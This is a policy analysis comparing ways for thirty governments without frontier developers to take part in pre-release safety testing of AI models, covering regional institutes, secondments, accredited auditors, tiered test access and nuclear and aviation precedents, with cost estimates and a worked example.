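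Thirty governments could not each run a separate test in the four weeks. If the developer can support two teams at a time and each team needs a week, only eight would finish. Testing by all thirty would take fifteen weeks, and if each week's delay cost the developer $12 million, the extra eleven weeks would cost $132 million. Admitting every government at once would avoid the delay, but if each had a 1% chance a year of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 26%. Most teams would also ask the model much the same questions. The governments therefore have to share testers, results or decisions.

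### Enlarging the Network

In 2024 Adan and colleagues proposed three kinds of membership for the Network. Core members, countries with an established institute, would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is just beginning, would join working groups and see some of the material but have no vote. Observers, including other governments, universities and companies, would contribute to particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and a few rotating places for other core members.

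CSIS suggested partnerships through bodies such as the G20 for countries that lack a minimum level of expertise. It also wanted each member's influence to match its contribution, and expected this to put Britain and the United States in charge.

Neither proposal sets criteria that a government could check itself against. Usable criteria might require a government mandate, three full-time technical staff, a published evaluation of an open-weight model and an outside security check. India could then show that it qualified, or see which conditions it did not yet meet.

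A secretariat of ten people would cost only $2 million a year, at $150,000 per person plus $500,000 for meetings. Adan and colleagues suggest that contributions could eventually depend on members' GDP, and that a joint fund could pay for members who cannot afford to take part.

The main weakness is that a seat does not give a government access to unreleased models. In the example, perhaps six of the thirty governments become core members and the rest associates. All thirty can help write the tests, but Britain and the United States still run them. Associate membership could also become permanent, since the core members would decide who moves up.

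Some proposals for cooperation between institutes are narrower than the present Network. One of the models in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) includes only the governments that signed at Seoul, and another adds China. Both would leave out India, Brazil and Kenya, although Kenya already belongs to the Network.

### Lending staff to an existing institute

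CSIS recommended research exchanges as an early form of cooperation because they cost relatively little. A secondment would go further. Indonesia, for example, would pay one of its engineers to work at AISI for a year and then return home. If salary, housing and travel came to $150,000 per engineer, six secondments would cost $900,000 a year.

Secondees would pick up skills they couldn't learn from a guide, such as how to tell a weak model from a badly run test. They would also bring local knowledge to the team while the developer could still change the model. But with six places a year, each of the thirty governments would get one every five years.

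Secondment is a good way to train testers, but it represents their governments poorly because a secondee works for the host. She could not publish a finding that AISI wanted to keep private, and her confidentiality agreement would probably stop her from telling her own minister. British security clearance normally requires several years' residence in the country, so she might never see the hacking or biological tests. A developer or the US government could also object to her presence.

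### Sharing a regional institute

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa proposes a safety institute that would operate through the African Union. She doubts that every African country could build its own. She also wants the institute to include civil society groups because they often see harm before it appears in any official report.

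Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, prefer a permanent task force under the Africa AI Council, a body started by the 40-country alliance Smart Africa. They think a task force could start sooner than national bodies, which are expected to take one to two years or more under other plans. It could build on existing centres such as the ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute. In South-East Asia, ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) similarly argues for an ASEAN safety network over separate institutes, but warns that members differ widely in readiness.

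None of these proposals comes with a budget. Five teams like the small African one costed above, each serving six governments, would cost about $3.7 million a year, or $122,300 per government. That would pay for querying models with their safeguards on. If six governments shared a full institute with the typical 2024 budget of $10 million, each would pay about $1.7 million. Australia's new institute has a smaller budget of A$29.9 million over four years, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

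In the example, the five teams would work at the same time as AISI, so they would not delay the launch. They could cover many more languages than one institute in London could.

The main difficulty is political, because six governments have to agree on a host, a director and a list of tests, and some neighbours are enemies. Congo, for example, accuses Rwanda of backing the M23 rebels, though both countries belong to the African Union. Latin America has no regional framework to build on, and *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes binding regional agreements as unlikely. It describes training, incident reporting and shared definitions of risk as more promising, and these don't require anyone to hand over secrets. A Latin American team might do better to start with three or four willing governments than to wait for the whole region.

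### Publishing results in a common format

The Paris declaration's signatories have already promised to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as signatories, in addition to the six states on Canada's list. Britain's signature matters most because AISI has the most findings to publish.

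The declaration does not describe the format. A useful one would include the exact model version, test dates, active safeguards, languages, number of runs, computing budget and the developer's response. These details are necessary because differences in method can distort scores, as they did in the Network's 2024 pilot.

CSIS compares safety institutes with the American agency that crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars, which buyers can use without running their own tests. A single rating of an AI model could soon mislead, though, because the developer can change the model or its safeguards within days, while a car stays much the same after its test. A dated report that states the test conditions would be safer.

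Three people could probably run the format and its repository for about $400,000 a year, and it would delay nothing. But readers have no influence on what the testers examine. In the example, thirty governments learn on release day or later how the model did on questions that others chose. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluators only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so they can keep choosing their testers. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the text for lacking enforcement power.

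### Hiring an accredited auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organisations check developers' safety claims using confidential information, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers move to this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

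Some of their safeguards would suit excluded governments well. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. The developer's board would get the full report, and outsiders would get a summarised or redacted version. Findings would lapse when the model changed enough to make them unreliable. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

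Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal for investors, insurers, customers and policymakers, but a group of thirty governments could adapt it. Each government would submit three questions to an auditor, who would merge overlapping questions into perhaps forty tests, hire native speakers where necessary, and report the results to all thirty. Fifteen specialists working twenty days at $2,000 a day would cost $600,000, and translators, reviewers and computing perhaps another $400,000, for a total of about $1 million per model. Testing six models a year would therefore cost each government about $200,000.

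The weakness of this design is that the auditor may favor whoever pays it. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, but the developer has less reason to give access to one paid by the thirty governments. The governments would also need a role in accreditation, or they would be relying on a firm that an American body had approved to examine an American company.

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that the promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors, a fair question even though Desai's company sells AI audits. Other governments could ask the companies now to add the governments' questions to the auditors' terms, or at least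 to share the redacted reports.

### Dividing the tests into tiers

Much of the case for secrecy concerns hacking and biological weapons. A test of whether a model gives correct polling dates in Hausa does not need the same protection. Adan and colleagues suggested that methods for national security tests might stay among institutes whose countries already share intelligence, while the whole Network could work on other evaluations. Access to the models could be divided the same way.

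| | Open tier | Supervised tier | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tests | Local-language safeguards, election information, health advice, child safety | Fraud by AI agents, organised attempts to get past safeguards | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons |
| What testers receive | Queries with safeguards on | Monitored sessions with simulated targets | Safeguards off, and some internal data |
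| Who can take part | Any government with a trained team and a confidentiality agreement | Teams that pass a security check | A few institutes with cleared staff and secure sites |
| Who sees the results | All participants at once, the public at release | All participants, the public after a fix | The institutes and the developer; others learn what they tested and whether the model passed |

The open tier would catch failures that tests for hacking or biological weapons do not cover. Orembo cites the UN scientific panel's finding that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. A nurse in Kano could recognise that mistake without a security clearance. The Global South AI Safety Research Network, launched in 2026, could supply some of the tests. Multilingual benchmarks are among its five main projects, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South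 AI Safety Research Network*.

A test should go in the open tier if it does not require the safeguards to be off, its transcript would not help an attacker, and its result could not do harm before the developer fixes the problem. Subject alone is a poor way to sort tests, because "health" includes both the dose of a malaria drug and the way to grow a dangerous bacterium. Similarly, an election test might involve asking where to vote or having an agent run hundreds of fake accounts.

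A result from one tier can also matter in another. A reviewer who gets around the safeguards in Hausa to obtain a fake bank message may have found a method that also works on requests about nerve agents. She should report it at once to the developer and a restricted-tier institute. The other participants should hear about it once the developer has fixed the problem or after a set period, perhaps thirty days. Without a deadline, a developer could keep an embarrassing result secret by never fixing the problem.

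No known proposal specifies who would assign tests to tiers. Developers know their models best but would be tempted to call embarrassing tests sensitive. The US government could do it, but it has kept its own testing framework private. A seven-member panel seems better, with two from restricted-tier institutes, four from governments in different regions and one independent scientist. Developers' security staff would give evidence but not vote. The panel would settle the list twice a year, between launches, so that arguments about it didn't take up the four weeks. A new test would start in the restricted tier and move down after ten working days unless the panel gave written reasons to keep it there.

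A government should be able to appeal if it thinks a test is in the wrong tier or if the panel refuses to admit it. Three reviewers from outside the panel would decide an appeal about a tier within ten working days, and at least one would have clearance to read the secret evidence. Meanwhile, a restricted-tier institute would run the disputed test for the government and report whether the model passed. If the panel refused to admit a government, it would have to name the published condition that the government had failed, and the government could reapply after fixing the problem. If the panel refused for diplomatic reasons, it would have to say so.

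The deadlines matter because international appeals are slow. Qatar took its neighbours' closure of their airspace to the aviation agency in 2017. The International Court of Justice did not confirm that the agency could even hear the case until 2020, by which time an AI model would be long obsolete.

Appeal decisions would bind only those who had agreed to the system. OpenAI could still refuse access to a team that had won its appeal, and the US government could still tell OpenAI to refuse.

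A more basic objection to tiers is that they could give developing countries only the low-stakes tests, while the same two governments kept the ones that might stop a launch. Two rules would reduce this risk. Any team that met the published security standard could apply to move up a tier, and governments in the open tier could submit questions for the restricted institutes to put to the model. Even so, most of the thirty would never see a hacking test and would have to trust those who had.

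### What the nuclear and aviation agencies do

Proposals for a stronger system usually borrow from one of two agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. If the agency's board finds a country in breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA also helps members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power.

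The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states and writes minimum standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and air traffic control. The government of the country where an aircraft is designed normally certifies it, and other governments recognise certificates that meet ICAO's standards. ICAO does not certify aircraft or punish airlines, but it audits how well each government supervises aviation and publishes results. Governments that depart from a standard are supposed to declare the difference.

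Several of these practices could transfer to AI testing:

- The IAEA sends coded samples to laboratories in several countries, which don't know where the samples came from. Evaluators in Brazil, Kenya and Britain could grade the same unlabelled transcripts, and a large disagreement would expose a weak or biased grader.
- A country can reject a particular IAEA inspector without rejecting inspection. A developer could have the same right over named testers, with a limit on its use, since Iran barred several experienced inspectors in 2023.
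- ICAO's audits suggest a way to examine AISI and CAISI. Reviewers from other countries would check how the institutes test, without needing the model.
- Some small countries already pool aviation inspectors. The East African Community has a regional safety agency in Uganda, which is a practical precedent for a shared AI team.

Aviation also shows the danger of relying on one country's certificate. Most regulators accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second fatal crash, in March 2019, Ethiopia, China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft before the United States did. They could act because they controlled their airspace. Nigeria could similarly suspend its ministries' use of an AI model, but it cannot stop a criminal in another country from using a copy.

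The agencies' powers are much harder to transfer than their methods. The IAEA's inspections are based on duties in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The aviation convention binds governments, which use national law to require manufacturers to seek certificates. The United States and China have accepted no comparable duty to let others test their companies' models, and the developers' promises are voluntary.

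### A new international institution

The governments behind the Call for Control want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The Finnish president's text of the call includes no budget and does not specify who would have to admit inspectors.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would monitor safeguards, promote access to AI, and grow in stages. The paper answers the objection that inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium by arguing that training a frontier model still takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy, which are easier to monitor. This is a good answer for limits on training but a weaker one for testing, because electricity use doesn't show whether a model will help someone make anthrax.

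The same work discusses a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues that is modelled more closely on the aviation agency. It would create an organisation to certify whether each country regulates its AI industry properly, leaving national regulators to oversee the companies. Most of the thirty governments have no frontier developers, so they would gain a say in how the United States and China supervise their developers, but would not gain testers of their own.

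*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would add verification built into chips. The agency would negotiate standards, use the chips to certify compliance, audit disputed cases and suspend certificates for continued breaches. A suspended party would find it harder to connect to compliant systems. The paper acknowledges that diplomacy is slower than AI development and that companies could capture the regulator.

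Several recent papers focus on what inspectors could check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, explore what the two leading countries could verify about each other. An agreement between those two countries might make everyone safer, but it would not need to include other governments.

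The Lowy Institute sees a role for countries without frontier developers as inspectors. Others may trust them more because they have no company to favour and less to gain from stealing a developer's methods. The institute points to Australia, which helped to rescue the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 by taking the stalled text to the UN General Assembly and now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring stations. Brazil or Kenya could make the same argument, and neither is as close an ally of the United States as Australia is.

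A new agency would be by far the most expensive design. The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, so even an agency a tenth of its size would cost over €40 million a year. Negotiations would probably take years, and the thirty governments would still need the United States to let the inspectors in.

### How the example turns out

Nigeria is one of the thirty governments. Suppose somebody discovers on the fourteenth day of testing that the model writes convincing fake bank messages in Hausa but refuses to write them in English.

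| Design | Who sees findings before release | What could leak | What happens to the Hausa problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Network | British and American testers; members may get a summary | The summary | AISI finds it only if Nigeria got Hausa into the shared tests |
| Seconded staff | The host institute, including six visitors | What a visitor tells her government | The host finds it if a visitor speaks Hausa, and decides whether to object |
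| Regional institutes | Each team and its six governments | Transcripts that show how to fool the model | The West African team objects, and its governments can postpone buying the model |
| Common format | Existing testers only | Very little | Nobody looks for it before release |
| Accredited auditor | The auditor and the developer's board; governments get a redacted report | Company secrets | The auditor tests it if Nigeria asked, and records an objection |
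| New institution | Inspectors and a board of governments | Findings on every developer, held in one place | The board can demand a fix if the United States has accepted that power |

In every design except the last, the developer can release the model over a tester's objection, but it risks more by doing so in some designs than in others. An objection raised within AISI may stay private, whereas one from a regional institute would reach six governments that buy software. Testers should therefore report serious findings by the fifteenth working day, which leaves the developer a week to fix them, and the developer should respond in writing before launch.

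The scores below run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a high score for leak risk, cost or delay means the risk, cost or delay is small. They are rough judgements for the thirty governments as a group.

| Design | Voice | Test quality | Leak risk | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty separate tests | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger Network | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Seconded staff | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
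| Regional institutes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Common format | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accredited auditor | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| New institution | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Regional institutes limited to the open tier | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the common format would get a high total while giving the thirty governments no say. Regional teams in the open tier look like the best starting point. They add tests that AISI is unlikely to run and never hold a version of the model with its safeguards off. Their voice score is only 3 because they would have no direct part in the hacking and biological tests. An accredited auditor could partly fill that gap by putting the governments' questions to the model in a secure place.

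### What can begin without the United States

Any design that depends on unreleased American models needs the US government to at least tolerate it, since the government intervened at short notice in both June and September. US consent can mean a formal vote, a licence or simply no objection from the White House.

A new institution with verification powers needs much more than that. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* recommends linked national and international standards but says the United States should lead them, which would give Washington more influence than other governments. Changing the Network's membership rules probably requires American agreement too, since CSIS described the Network's members as deciding by consensus or by opting in.

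The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a partial precedent for starting without the great powers. It has never entered into force because several countries, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it, yet its monitoring stations operate. The precedent is only partial because a seismic station in Australia can detect an explosion in another country without that country's help, while examining an unreleased model requires access from the company that holds it.

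Secondments need outside approval only for some kinds of work. Britain can decide on its own to invite an Indonesian engineer to work on testing methods and open-weight models, but letting her work on an unreleased OpenAI model would require OpenAI's agreement and perhaps the US government's.

Work on the common format can start now, since Britain, France, Canada and Japan have signed up to it and can publish their own findings. Regional teams can also start now by testing open-weight models and public products with the safeguards on. The panel that sorts tests into tiers can begin its work too, and several governments can start writing a joint standard for accrediting auditors. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports a similar view from a panel discussion, that middle powers such as Singapore and Malaysia can shape AI safety by pooling resources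 and using their markets.

A developer can also make an agreement with a government that hosts no frontier company. According to the Lowy Institute, Anthropic has signed a memorandum with Australia that provides for joint safety evaluations with the Australian institute, alongside those of the United States, Britain and Japan. This is a modest precedent, because Australia is an American ally and is still not publicly known to have tested an unreleased model.

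A West African team that had published a year of competent tests could ask Anthropic or OpenAI for the same terms, limited to the open tier. The team would query the model with every safeguard on, a few weeks before any customer could. A developer could still refuse because of the extra work or the risk to its launch secrets, but it would be hard to argue that the queries threatened national security.
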